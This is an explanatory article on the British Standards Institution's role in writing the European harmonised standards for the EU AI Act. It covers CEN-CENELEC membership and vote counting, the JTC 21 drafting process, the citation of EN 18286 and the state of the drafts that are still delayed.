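# BSI's role in European AI standardization and the EU AI Act

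## BSI, European standards and the AI Act

The British Standards Institution (BSI) is the United Kingdom's national standards body. It publishes the country's national standards and represents the UK in European and international standards bodies. A standard is a document that sets out an agreed way of doing something, such as testing a helmet or keeping records of software faults. BSI helps write the European standards that support the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), which the European Union (EU) adopted in 2024. Although the UK had no vote on the Act, having left the EU in 2020, it votes through BSI on the standards that set out how companies can comply with it.

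British companies have a direct interest in the result because the Act covers any provider that places an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A "provider" is, roughly, whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name.

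### BSI and the bodies it belongs to

BSI began in 1901 as a committee of engineers and now operates under a Royal Charter. The UK government appoints it as the national standards body, but BSI is not a government department. It runs committees of outside experts from industry, universities, consumer groups and public bodies, publishes British Standards, and sends delegations to the European and international bodies where countries write standards together. BSI also has a commercial business that audits and certifies companies, tests products and sells training. A firm can buy a standard from BSI and then pay BSI to certify that the firm follows it. BSI's seat in the European and international bodies comes with its government appointment, and the certification business has no vote there.

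CEN (the European Committee for Standardization) and CENELEC (the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization) are private associations of national standards bodies from 34 countries. CENELEC covers electrical engineering and CEN most other fields. Neither is an EU institution. BSI remains a full member of both and is the only member in its membership class. When CEN or CENELEC adopts a European Standard (EN), members bound to implement it must publish it unchanged as a national standard, so the British editions have "BS EN" before their number.

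The worldwide counterparts of CEN and CENELEC are ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission), which divide subjects in roughly the same way. Their members can choose whether to adopt an international standard nationally. ISO and IEC handle AI in a joint committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). CEN and CENELEC also have a joint AI committee, JTC 21, whose secretariat is at Danish Standards. They have tasked JTC 21 with adopting suitable international standards, including those from SC 42, and writing European standards that support EU law and meet European needs.

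Countries take part in all four organisations through national delegations. A company cannot simply join JTC 21, and neither can a professor; the European Commission tells interested experts to apply through their national standards body. For someone in Britain that means BSI, whose national committee on AI, ART/1, forms the UK position for both JTC 21 and SC 42. (The third recognised European body, the telecommunications institute ETSI, lets companies join directly, but the Commission addressed its AI Act request to CEN and CENELEC.)

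### From a legal duty to a presumption of conformity

The AI Act places its most detailed requirements on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives as examples software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates people for credit, and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery. The Act states these requirements in general terms. Article 15 calls for "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" but does not specify what level is appropriate for a CV-sorting tool. EU product law has worked this way for decades, with legislators setting the aims and standards bodies supplying the technical detail.

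Article 17 is a good example because it is the first part of the Act to have gone through the whole process. It requires every provider of a high-risk system to run a quality management system, a documented set of policies, procedures and instructions that keeps the organisation in line with the Act. The article lists thirteen elements the system must include, among them a strategy for regulatory compliance, procedures for testing before, during and after development, data management, the reporting of serious incidents, and a division of responsibility among managers and staff. It does not specify how thorough the testing must be or what evidence would satisfy an inspector.

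To fill such gaps, the Commission issues a standardisation request, a formal decision that asks the European bodies for standards to support a particular law. Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standardisation, gives it the power to do this, but the bodies may refuse. Adach reported in October, in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026), that the Commission has since proposed a new regulation to replace that law. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) gives only a brief instruction for Article 17, asking for specifications for quality management systems that "comprehensively cover all elements" of the article.

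CEN and CENELEC then draft the standard through JTC 21 and adopt it by a vote of the national bodies. The result here was EN 18286, *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, which CEN and CENELEC approved in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. They had published it by the end of July, and BSI sells the same text to British users, as BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) describes. A European Standard that CEN or CENELEC adopts at the Commission's request to support EU harmonisation law is a harmonised standard. Each one written for the AI Act must include an Annex Z, which matches its clauses to the legal requirements they serve and states which requirements the standard leaves out.

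A standard adopted by CEN and CENELEC has no legal effect under the Act until the Commission has checked the text against the law. Several Commission officials sit in JTC 21 as "European Counsellors". They attend meetings and raise problems early but, the Commission stresses, do not draft. Once a standard is finished, the Commission assesses its substance and, if the assessment is positive, adopts a decision to publish the standard's reference in the *Official Journal of the European Union*, as it explained in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman. The reference is only the standard's number and title. The Commission did this for EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, by Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert. For nearly three months before that, providers could buy and follow the standard but got no legal benefit from doing so.

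That benefit is the presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that a provider who follows a cited harmonised standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A regulator can rebut the presumption, but has to prove that the provider is in breach. The presumption extends only to those requirements, which is why the annex matters so much to the people negotiating the text.

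It is not entirely clear that the presumption of conformity under Article 40 of the Act covers Article 17. In the recitals to its 2025 request, the Commission described the presumption as covering the essential requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which concern the AI system itself. Article 17, which concerns the provider's organisation, is outside that range. The Commission nonetheless asked for a standard on Article 17 and cited the result. In a recital to their 2026 amendment of the Act, EU legislators also referred to harmonised standards that give a presumption of conformity with its "requirements or obligations", which is broad enough to include Article 17. The broader reading seems to be in use, though the narrower wording leaves room for legal dispute.

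### What a provider must do without a standard

Harmonised standards are voluntary. A company may design its own quality management system instead of following EN 18286 and still sell its product lawfully in the EU. But if a provider does not apply the relevant harmonised standards in full, Article 17 requires it to document how it will make the system comply. In that case, the technical documentation for each system must also describe in detail the solutions the provider chose. Without a presumption of conformity, the company has to persuade the authorities that it meets each requirement.

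For high-risk biometric systems, the decision to apply standards also affects who assesses conformity. Their providers may assess it themselves only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications in full. Otherwise they must use a notified body, an outside organisation with official authority to assess products. Providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment or exam-scoring tools, assess their own conformity whether or not they use standards. Common specifications are technical rules that the European Commission may write if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate. They give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards.

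Harmonised standards are voluntary, but most companies will prefer a route that regulators have already accepted to one they must defend alone, which a small company may be unable to afford. The EU's Court of Justice has gone some way towards treating these standards as public law. In March 2024, in a case that Public.Resource.Org brought against the Commission, it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them, even though private associations own the copyright and national bodies sell the copies. Their practical and legal weight also makes a vote in CEN and CENELEC worth having for a country outside the EU.

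### What the Commission asked for

The Commission made its first AI standardization request, M/593, on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, so the request was based on the proposal. CEN and CENELEC accepted it and had until April 2025 to deliver standards on ten subjects, which have not changed since. The articles listed beside the subjects in the table come from the 2025 version of the request, which follows the final Act.

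| Subject of the requested standards | Article of the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Risk management systems | 9 |
| Governance and quality of datasets | 10 |
| Record keeping through logging | 12 |
| Transparency and information for users | 13 |
| Human oversight | 14 |
| Accuracy | 15(3) |
| Robustness | 15(4) |
| Cybersecurity | 15(5) |
| Quality management, including monitoring after sale | 17 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 |

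The Commission did not list Article 11, on technical documentation, as a separate subject. It told CEN and CENELEC to cover technical documentation in the other standards, particularly the one on quality management. It also wanted the standards on all ten subjects to form a single system with common terms, so a delay or a changed definition in one can hold up others.

By September 2024 CEN and CENELEC were reporting significant delays. The Commission responded on 23 June 2025 with the decision now numbered M/613. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes M/613 as an amendment to M/593. That fits its purpose, but legally it repeals and replaces the 2023 decision, because the Commission judged the changes too extensive for an amendment. The Commission aligned the detailed requirements with the final Act and asked for progress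 reports every three months. It also told CEN and CENELEC not to base harmonised standards on ISO or IEC texts unless those were compatible with the Act's purpose and approach.

The new deadline was 31 August 2025, barely ten weeks away. The same decision gave CEN and CENELEC two months from notification to submit an updated work programme, so the plan could arrive about a week before the standards were due. It is hard to believe that anyone involved expected the standards on time. The standards missed that deadline, as they had missed the first. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in an update of 21 October 2026, listed EN 18286 as the only harmonised standard published and the rest as still in development. M/613 expires on 28 February 2027, about nine months before the first high-risk duties are now due to begin.

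The request covers only high-risk systems. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for these models. It points their developers to a code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

### The amended timetable

Under the original Act, most duties for high-risk AI systems were to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", moved that date. The regulation became law on 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

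The new date depends on why a system counts as high-risk. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education, biometrics and access to essential services, the duties apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. For AI that is itself a product under the EU safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Recital 40 of the amending regulation sets out both dates. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the same dates for the amended Article 113, which sets when the Act applies.

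Late standards were one stated reason for the postponement. Parliament and Council blamed a heavier compliance burden than they had expected on the "delayed preparation of standards" and on member states' slowness in setting up governance and conformity assessment. Recital 40 also lists the lack of guidance and common specifications as a cause. The text does not apportion the delay among these causes, so it does not support blaming JTC 21 alone. But the standards problem was severe. On 2 August 2026, when the main duties were due to start, CEN and CENELEC had published one of the requested harmonised standards and the Commission had cited none.

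The duties will begin on the new dates whether or not the remaining standards are ready. If a provider has lawfully placed one unit of a high-risk system on the EU market before the relevant date, it may continue selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. The amendment also creates more work for the standards bodies, because Parliament and Council want the Commission to request further standards, without undue delay, for companies that must satisfy both the AI Act and a product safety law. Those standards are to build on the ones that JTC 21 has yet to finish.

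## How BSI kept its membership and how its vote counts

CEN and CENELEC had built their membership rules around countries that belonged to the EU or the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), or that were on the way to joining. EFTA consists of Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. The UK left the EU without joining EFTA, so BSI no longer met the requirements, according to KAN's *New CEN and CENELEC membership concept*. (KAN is a German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standards work.)

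CEN and CENELEC agreed a transitional period that kept BSI a member until 31 December 2021. On 24 June 2021 their General Assemblies, where each national member has one vote, "overwhelmingly agreed" to revise the statutes, according to CEN-CENELEC's announcement. The revision created a membership category that BSI could join. CEN-CENELEC gave largely commercial reasons, saying that businesses would be able to trade in a stable system and rely on compatible standards across Europe. In return, BSI would continue to adopt European Standards unchanged and withdraw British ones that conflicted with them, as every member must.

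BSI then underwent an external assessment over the summer, with confirmation due in November, and moved into the new category on 1 January 2022. The category is open in principle to other countries, but its conditions were very probably written with BSI in mind.

### Blue, Red and Yellow

The statutes now divide members into three types by their country's relationship with the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends the EU's single market to Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Every EEA country except Liechtenstein has a national body in CEN. The table's last column gives each type's share of the total population, which CEN uses to weight votes.

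| Type | Whose national body | Members in 2026 | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | A country in the EEA | 29 | 72.6% |
| Red | An EFTA country outside the EEA, or a candidate for EU membership | 4 (North Macedonia, Serbia, Switzerland, Türkiye) | 16.4% |
| Yellow | Another European country with a suitable EU agreement | 1 (United Kingdom) | 11.0% |

The change of category made almost no difference to BSI's technical work at first. BSI kept its right to send experts, propose new standards, apply to run committee secretariats and nominate committee chairs, according to *BSI continues membership of CEN and CENELEC*, a notice from BMTA, a British association of testing and measurement companies. BSI also kept its seat on the two Technical Boards, where each national member has one permanent delegate. The boards control the programme of standards work and decide whether to accept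 requests from the Commission.

BMTA mentioned "some changes" to BSI's place in the governing bodies. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 1* (2024), the Administrative Board that directs CEN's business has a president and twelve other members, four from each of three groups. Group A consists of the four Blue-type members that contribute most in fees and committee secretariats, at present the French, German, Italian and Spanish bodies. BSI cannot enter Group A however much it contributes. It sits in Group B, where ten national bodies compete for four seats.

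A Yellow-type member must also have completed five years of membership before its candidate takes office as president. Candidates from Blue- and Red-type members are eligible at once. If the five years run from BSI's change of category, BSI will complete them on 1 January 2027.

### The conditions of Yellow-type membership

The conditions for Yellow-type membership described here come from the January 2024 edition of the regulations, which CEN-CENELEC has since replaced with a 2025 edition, according to its *Reference documents*. A Yellow-type member must be the national standards body of a European country that has an agreement with the EU. The country must show that its rules converge with or are compatible with "the essential regulations that support the Single Market" in the fields where CEN or CENELEC works. The agreement should include a way to settle disputes about technical barriers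 to trade.

The country's own law, or its agreement with the EU, should also contain at least two of the following:

- provisions on the participation of its standards bodies in European or regional standards organisations;
- a presumption of conformity with national law for those who use harmonised European Standards voluntarily;
- some other evidence of equivalent convergence towards European standards and processes.

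The UK's agreement is the Trade and Cooperation Agreement, which has governed most trade with the EU since Brexit. The UK also has "designated standards", which the government recognises as a way to show compliance with British product law. BMTA cited both when it reported that BSI would keep its membership.

The regulations do not list the "essential regulations", so it is unclear whether the AI Act is one of them. It arguably is, because it harmonises rules for products across the single market and JTC 21 writes standards for it. An assessor could therefore ask how British AI rules compare with the Act. But the test concerns the UK's regulatory framework as a whole, so the UK would not obviously fail it over a difference in one law.

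BSI faces closer supervision than other members. It must submit a compliance assessment every year, whereas Blue- and Red-type members report every three years and can assess themselves if they hold a quality management certificate. Assessors from other member bodies carry out two of every three BSI assessments, and the third is an external assessment that examines regulatory compatibility. BSI must also report twice a year which European Standards it has adopted that support British legislation. On top of the usual membership fee, it pays a contribution that CEN and CENELEC calculate from the operating grants they receive from the EU and EFTA.

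A member can resign in writing. If it gives notice in the first half of a year, it leaves at the end of that year, and otherwise at the end of the next. CEN or CENELEC may expel a member that

- ceases to be a separate legal entity;
- still has not paid its fees in full six weeks after a formal notice;
- no longer meets the membership criteria;
- seriously breaches its obligations;
- repeatedly fails to take part in General Assembly meetings.

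BSI is more exposed than most members to the third of these grounds, because its eligibility depends on the UK government's choices about regulation and trade. But expulsion would be slow, with an indicative timetable of about 39 weeks. A monitoring committee first asks the member to fix the problem, then the case goes to the Presidential Committee, which CEN and CENELEC share, and finally to the General Assembly. The assembly can suspend some of the member's rights while it waits for a remedy. Expulsion requires a two-thirds majority in a secret ballot.

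### Regulation 2022/2480 and double counting

BSI had been a Yellow-type member for less than a year when the EU changed the law on who may decide about standards that the Commission requests. Regulation (EU) 2022/2480 of 14 December 2022 amended Regulation 1025/2012. It provides that only representatives of national bodies from the EEA may take certain decisions, as CEN-CENELEC (2023) told its committee officers. CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* lists the decisions covered:

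- accepting or refusing a standardisation request;
- accepting the new projects needed to fulfil it;
- adopting, revising or withdrawing the resulting standards and other documents;
- updating, after the final ballot, the Annex Z of a standard or the references to other documents in a homegrown one (written in Europe, not adopted from ISO or IEC);
- removing a standard's link to EU legislation.

Read literally, that rule would have taken away BSI's vote on every harmonised standard. The Technical Boards, on which BSI sits, unanimously agreed a softer arrangement. Everyone still votes, but CEN and CENELEC count the votes twice, once for all members and once for Blue-type members alone. If the two results differ, the Blue-type result decides. The Regulation applied from 9 July 2023, and double counting covered all decisions on Commission-requested work launched from 10 July.

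The older rules, which still apply to other European Standards, already gave EEA members an advantage. CEN counts all the votes first. If the proposal fails, CEN counts the Blue-type votes alone, and a pass in that count is enough for adoption. EEA members can therefore adopt a standard despite opposition from non-EEA members, but they cannot block one that the full membership has approved. Double counting gave them the power to block standards in work requested by the Commission.

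BSI could vote on whether to accept M/593, the Commission's May 2023 request for AI standards, under either the old or the new voting rules. Regulation 1025/2012 gives the standards bodies one month to reply to a request, so their Technical Boards probably decided before 10 July, without double counting. Any vote on M/613, which replaced M/593 in 2025, came under the new rules, as do ballots on the standards themselves.

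### How CEN counts the votes

CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), in force since January, set two thresholds for adopting a European Standard in CEN. At least 55% of the members voting must be in favour, and those in favour must represent at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. Abstentions do not count towards either figure. When the Commission has requested the work, CEN applies both thresholds first to the full membership and then to the Blue-type members.

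The UK accounts for 11.02% of the total population, behind Türkiye with 13.61% and Germany with 13.29%, and just ahead of France with 10.90%. The British vote is therefore the third heaviest of 34 in the first count, but it has no weight in the second.

The table shows the count for two ballots on a Commission-requested standard in which all 34 members vote. In each, three members oppose the text, so the 55% threshold is met and the population threshold decides the result.

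| | Germany, Türkiye and the UK oppose | Germany, France and the Netherlands oppose |
|---|---|---|
| All members in favour | 31 of 34 | 31 of 34 |
| Their share of the total population | 62.1% (fails) | 72.9% (passes) |
| Blue-type members in favour | 28 of 29 | 26 of 29 |
| Their share of the Blue-type population | 81.7% (passes) | 62.7% (fails) |
| Result | Adopted | Pending |

In the first ballot, Germany, BSI and the Turkish body together represent enough people to defeat the standard among the full membership. Of the three, only Germany is in the Blue-type count, and it cannot block the standard alone, so CEN adopts it. When a standard passes only the Blue-type count, all Blue-type members must implement it, along with any Red- or Yellow-type members that voted for it. Germany must therefore publish the standard despite voting against it, while BSI and the Turkish body do not have to.

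BSI would have to vote no to get that exemption. If it abstained, CEN would leave the British population out of the calculation, support in the first count would rise to 69.8%, and the standard would pass both counts. Every member, including BSI, would then have to implement it.

If the full membership approves a standard in the second ballot but the Blue-type members do not, the technical committee has two weeks to discuss the disagreement and advise the Technical Board. The board takes up the matter within another two weeks. BSI's delegate can take part in the board's discussion, but if the delegates cannot reach consensus, the Blue-type members alone decide by weighted vote.

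Assuming the same thresholds apply to that last vote, the standard would pass if the Netherlands merely abstained, because support among the Blue-type population would rise to 65.3%. BSI would have no vote at that point but would have to implement the standard, even if it had abstained in the original ballot, because the exemption covers only standards that fail the first count.

(This procedure is for the Formal Vote, the final ballot on a draft. If a result is pending at the earlier Enquiry, the committee deals with the disagreement alongside the other comments and waits for the Formal Vote.)

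CENELEC instead requires a simple majority of the votes cast and 71% of the weighted votes, using fixed weights from 3 to 29. The UK has a weight of 29, the same as France, Germany, Italy and Türkiye, but that is only 7.0% of the total. Both of the ballots above would pass under these rules, and BSI would have to implement both standards.

The difference matters for JTC 21 because it is a joint committee. Each of its projects has either CEN or CENELEC as its lead organisation, and the ballot follows that organisation's rules. A joint committee can change a project's lead by simple majority if it thinks the project's content calls for the change.

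### What a British vote can and cannot do

BSI cannot block a harmonised standard that the Blue-type members want, however many allies it finds outside the EEA. The five Red- and Yellow-type members together represent 27.4% of the population, less than the roughly 35% needed to defeat a text in the first count. The UK and Türkiye could reach that share with Germany or France, but not with Italy alone. Defeating the text in the first count would achieve little, because it would still be adopted on the Blue-type count.

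BSI also cannot get a standard adopted if the Blue-type members reject it. Its yes vote can at most help produce a pending result, which sends the text to the Technical Board for another discussion.

The British vote could decide whether a harmonised standard survives a ballot in one situation, when the Blue-type members are already divided. If BSI joined Germany, France and the Netherlands in voting no in the second example above, support in the first count would drop from 72.9% to 61.9%, both counts would fail, and CEN would reject the text. If BSI voted yes or abstained, the text would remain pending and might still pass. Defeating a text this way would take a fairly unusual set of votes, including a no vote from a large EEA country.

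BSI's vote can also affect its own obligations and sometimes those of other members. In the first example, a British yes would raise support among the full membership to 73.1%. The standard would then pass both counts, and the Turkish body would have to implement it too.

A British company could still use the European Standard if BSI were given an exemption. The AI Act's presumption of conformity does not depend on where a provider is based or on whether its national body has published the text. A company in Leeds that sells recruitment software in Germany could buy the standard from another national body and rely on it there, but it would lose the assurance that the British and European standards are the same.

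### What could change BSI's position

The restriction on BSI's vote comes from Regulation 1025/2012 as amended, which the EU is now revising. The Commission planned to revise it as part of a "European Product Act", together with the EU's general framework for product rules and its market surveillance law, according to KAN's *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape*. CEN and CENELEC supported revising the three laws in parallel, according to their *European Product Act*. The Commission has since made its proposal, but the current law remains in force until Parliament and Council adopt a new one.

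BSI would be most affected by a change to the rule that reserves decisions to EEA bodies. If legislators carry the rule over unchanged, double counting can continue. If they tighten it so that votes from outside the EEA may not count at all, CEN and CENELEC would have to drop the first count for Commission-requested work, and BSI would lose even the limited influence described above. Its membership would not automatically end, because membership depends on the statutes of CEN and CENELEC, which are private associations. BSI could presumably still send experts and comment on drafts.

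Talks between the UK and the EU could affect BSI's membership, since its category requires an agreement with the EU and compatible rules. A closer trade agreement would make the yearly assessments easier to pass, while a serious breakdown in relations could put its membership in doubt. BSI would get a vote in the Blue-type count only if the UK joined the EEA, either as an EU member or through EFTA. If the UK became a candidate for EU membership, or joined EFTA but stayed outside the EEA, BSI would move from Yellow to Red. It would then no longer face the extra fee or the yearly assessments, but it would still have no vote in the Blue-type count.

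## How JTC 21 drafts the standards and where the UK takes part

BSI votes on a European Standard near the end of its development, after experts have negotiated most of the text. British participants can influence that text from the first proposal onwards through JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. The committee had more than 200 registered experts, according to a letter of 8 January from the European Commission (2025). By July 2026 it had published 18 documents and had 35 in development, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official standards portal. Some of these, such as a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, have little to do with the Commission's request.

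JTC 21's working groups draft the standards. Working Group 2 handles risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, Working Group 4 handles logging, and Working Group 5 handles cybersecurity. Experts in Working Group 1 try to keep the standards consistent with one another and discuss how to broaden participation. Each group has a convenor, who runs the meetings, and each text has a project leader.

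### ART/1 and its experts

ART/1, BSI's committee on AI, had 118 experts in 2023, according to *Formal AI Standardization* by two BSI managers, Jones and Tan (2023). By their count, the members had 1,100 years of AI expertise in total, or about nine years each. Academics and researchers were the largest group, at 24%. Large companies provided 18%, smaller companies 14% and consultancies 8%, while 16% were individual experts. Government accounted for 6%, non-profit organisations and trade or professional associations for 4% each, and others for 6%.

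That was a big committee compared with Luxembourg's equivalent, which had 28 delegates in July 2026. BSI's current committee page, *ART/1*, gives no newer headcount but listed 110 projects in progress in June 2026, including international work from SC 42 as well as JTC 21's. Anyone who wants to join fills in a survey and uploads a CV.

Jones and Tan also wrote that the UK "leads on key development areas" in JTC 21, giving ISO/IEC 42006 as their one example. This standard sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. But SC 42 developed it, and it is separate from prEN 18285, the conformity assessment standard that JTC 21 is writing for the AI Act. The example is therefore better evidence of British leadership in AI standards generally than in the standards the Commission requested.

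Outsiders cannot easily find out who else from Britain leads work in JTC 21. The committee keeps its list of experts on a closed platform, which shows the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. Under the code of conduct for CEN and CENELEC meetings, participants who use information from the discussions must not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. The public therefore cannot count the British experts or trace a clause to the person who proposed it.

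### The route from proposal to citation

A project starts with a new work item proposal, which sets out the scope and purpose of the document. BSI posts these proposals on its website for public comment. One of these was *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, which proposed a technical report explaining how the harmonised standards fit together. ART/1 then decides the UK's position on whether the work should go ahead.

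Once the members have accepted a project, BSI can nominate experts to the working group. They take part as individuals and do not cast national votes. The UK probably has the most influence here, because a BSI expert who proposes a good clause only has to persuade the rest of the group, and BSI's weak position in double-counted ballots does not matter.

The Commission's European Counsellors take part in these discussions too. By February 2026 there were seven, five of them from the unit that supervises the AI Act's implementation, according to the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman. They have no vote, but in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail, the relationships between the standards, and their structure and scope. British experts have good reason to listen to them, since the Commission can refuse to cite the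 finished standard.

CEN and CENELEC do not allow working documents to circulate outside the bodies that cooperate in their work. A British company that wants to see an early draft therefore needs someone in ART/1 or a working group, or it has to wait for the public consultation.

ART/1's delegates represent the UK in the full committee, which sits above the working groups. The committee aims for consensus, which in standards work means general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus does not require unanimity. A well-argued British objection may delay a draft that a British vote could not block, but the other delegations can decide to proceed despite it.

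The draft then goes to Enquiry, a 12-week consultation that ends with a national vote. Anyone in the UK can comment through BSI, and ART/1 decides which comments to submit with its vote. BSI's page for the logging draft, *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework*, showed nine comments. That is few for a text that could determine what providers of high-risk AI must record, though ART/1 members can also raise points inside the committee.

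The working group goes through the comments from all countries and revises the draft. British experts in the group can then defend the UK's comments. The final text goes to an eight-week Formal Vote, in which BSI votes yes, votes no or abstains. If the text passes, CEN or CENELEC ratifies and publishes it, and BSI publishes the British edition.

BSI has no part in the Commission's decision to cite the standard in the *Official Journal*. EU member states and the European Parliament can formally object to a standard after it is cited, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. The UK government lost the right to object when the UK left the EU.

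### The shortcut of October 2025

In mid-October 2025 the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to speed up JTC 21's work. The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were then still due to begin in August 2026. Even with the measures, the boards hoped to have the standards only by the last quarter of 2026.

As one measure, the boards asked JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish the six most delayed drafts, which CEN-CENELEC did not name in its announcement. The working groups would receive the results "for information and final comments" before the Enquiry.

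The other measure allowed CEN and CENELEC to skip the Formal Vote and publish a draft if it passed its Enquiry. JTC 21 would leave the Enquiry comments for the next version of the standard, which it would start preparing immediately after publication.

Normally a national body can support a draft at Enquiry, ask for changes, and check the revised text before it votes again. Under the shortcut, the Enquiry vote is its last, and it votes on a text that the working group has not yet corrected. A body that finds a serious mistake must either oppose the whole standard or accept the mistake until the next version. By then, companies may have built their compliance systems around the first version.

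BSI has more to lose from the shortcut than larger EEA members such as Germany and France, which can threaten to help block a draft in the count that decides the result. BSI has to rely mainly on the quality of its comments, and the shortcut delays them. British experts outside the small drafting group also have less chance to shape the text, because it is nearly complete when it reaches them.

CEN-CENELEC defended the measures as a temporary response to urgent demand and a balance between speed and inclusiveness. It pointed out that the working groups would still see each draft and that the Enquiry would remain open to all members and stakeholders. It also said it had consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers, small firms and environmental interests. These are fair points about access, but they do not address the objection that a comment is worth less if nobody will act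 on it before publication. Any argument about the measures within JTC 21 took place in meetings with confidential minutes.

### How EN 18286 became the first harmonised standard

The quality management standard was further along than the others. JTC 21's draft went to Enquiry on 30 October 2025, two weeks after the boards' decision. The draft defined quality as compliance with all the AI Act requirements that apply to providers. It covered staff competence and environmental sustainability as well as the subjects in Article 17. An annex described how to consult people about effects on their fundamental rights.

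The draft had no normative references, so a provider could apply it without following any other standard. That probably made it easier to finish first.

EN 18286 appears to have gone to a Formal Vote by BSI and the other members instead of taking the shortcut. The catalogue entry for it, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), records "Closure of Vote - Formal Approval" on 11 June 2026 but does not give the result. In May, JTC 21 was already calling the text "FprEN 18286", a label for a final draft at the Formal Vote stage. The working group also seems to have revised the text after the Enquiry, because the catalogue's description of the scope includes a sentence, absent from the Enquiry draft, that the standard is primarily for organisations that supply high-risk systems.

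If both ballots ran for their usual length, the Enquiry ended on 22 January and the Formal Vote opened on 16 April, leaving the working group about twelve weeks to deal with the comments. The vote closed nearly six months before the catalogue's due date for that stage.

Digital Policy Alert dates the adoption to 12 July, which may be when CEN and CENELEC ratified the result. Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 followed on 14 October, and the Commission announced the citation five days later, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The process took fifty weeks from Enquiry to citation. Because the Commission can restrict a citation so that part of a standard gives no presumption of conformity, providers need to check the decision as well as the standard.

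### The drafts still in progress

JTC 21 sent three more of the requested standards to Enquiry in May 2026. The table shows the latest recorded stage of the main texts. Entries without a more specific stage come from Luxembourg's list of major standards, and no standard on that list has "robustness" in its title.

| Subject | Document | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited in October 2026 |
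| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry, May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry from 28 May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Enquiry from 7 May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development, July 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development, July 2026 |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | In development, July 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development, July 2026 |
| Accuracy (computer vision) | prEN 18281 | In development, July 2026 |
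| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development, July 2026 |

The draft in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires a provider to identify how its system could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, estimate and evaluate the risks, reduce them, and keep monitoring the results. The provider must also set objective criteria for the risk it will accept. But the draft does not replace the Act's general language with a fixed limit on acceptable risk, so two providers could follow it and accept different levels of risk.

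The cybersecurity draft, in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, is more specific. It sets out measures against corrupted training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to fool a model, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another and justify it in the technical documentation.

The logging draft, in CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, links record-keeping to the harm a system could do. If the harm would be irreversible, for example, the provider must keep logs long enough for someone to identify it and trace its cause. JTC 21 planned a single text on logging, transparency and human oversight, then split it into three. The risk management draft still cites the old combined title. The logging draft has the wrong standard number at the top of its pages, which suggests that it was prepared in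 a hurry.

These two drafts list each other as normative references, so JTC 21 cannot properly settle one without the other. The logging standard also relies on EN 18286 and on ISO/IEC 24970, an international logging standard that was still a draft in May.

The logging and cybersecurity drafts reached Enquiry more than fifteen and eight months, respectively, after their catalogue due dates. If the Enquiries ran for twelve weeks, logging closed on 20 August and cybersecurity on 30 July. Neither standard had come out by late October.

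In June, CEN's catalogue listed publication dates of 12 January 2027 for the cybersecurity standard and 30 May 2027 for the logging standard. Both dates miss the boards' target of late 2026, and the logging standard would also be published after the Commission's request expires in February. If the two drafts took as long as EN 18286 did, the Commission would cite them in April and May 2027. Providers would then have a little over six months before the first high-risk duties begin.

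### The complaint about transparency

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about JTC 21 on 16 July 2025. The Ombudsman investigates maladministration by EU institutions and has no authority over private associations such as CEN and CENELEC, so the complaint was against the Commission. The group argued that large technology companies dominated the committee and that the public had a right to know who was writing rules with legal effect. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, give the public access to minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests on the committee.

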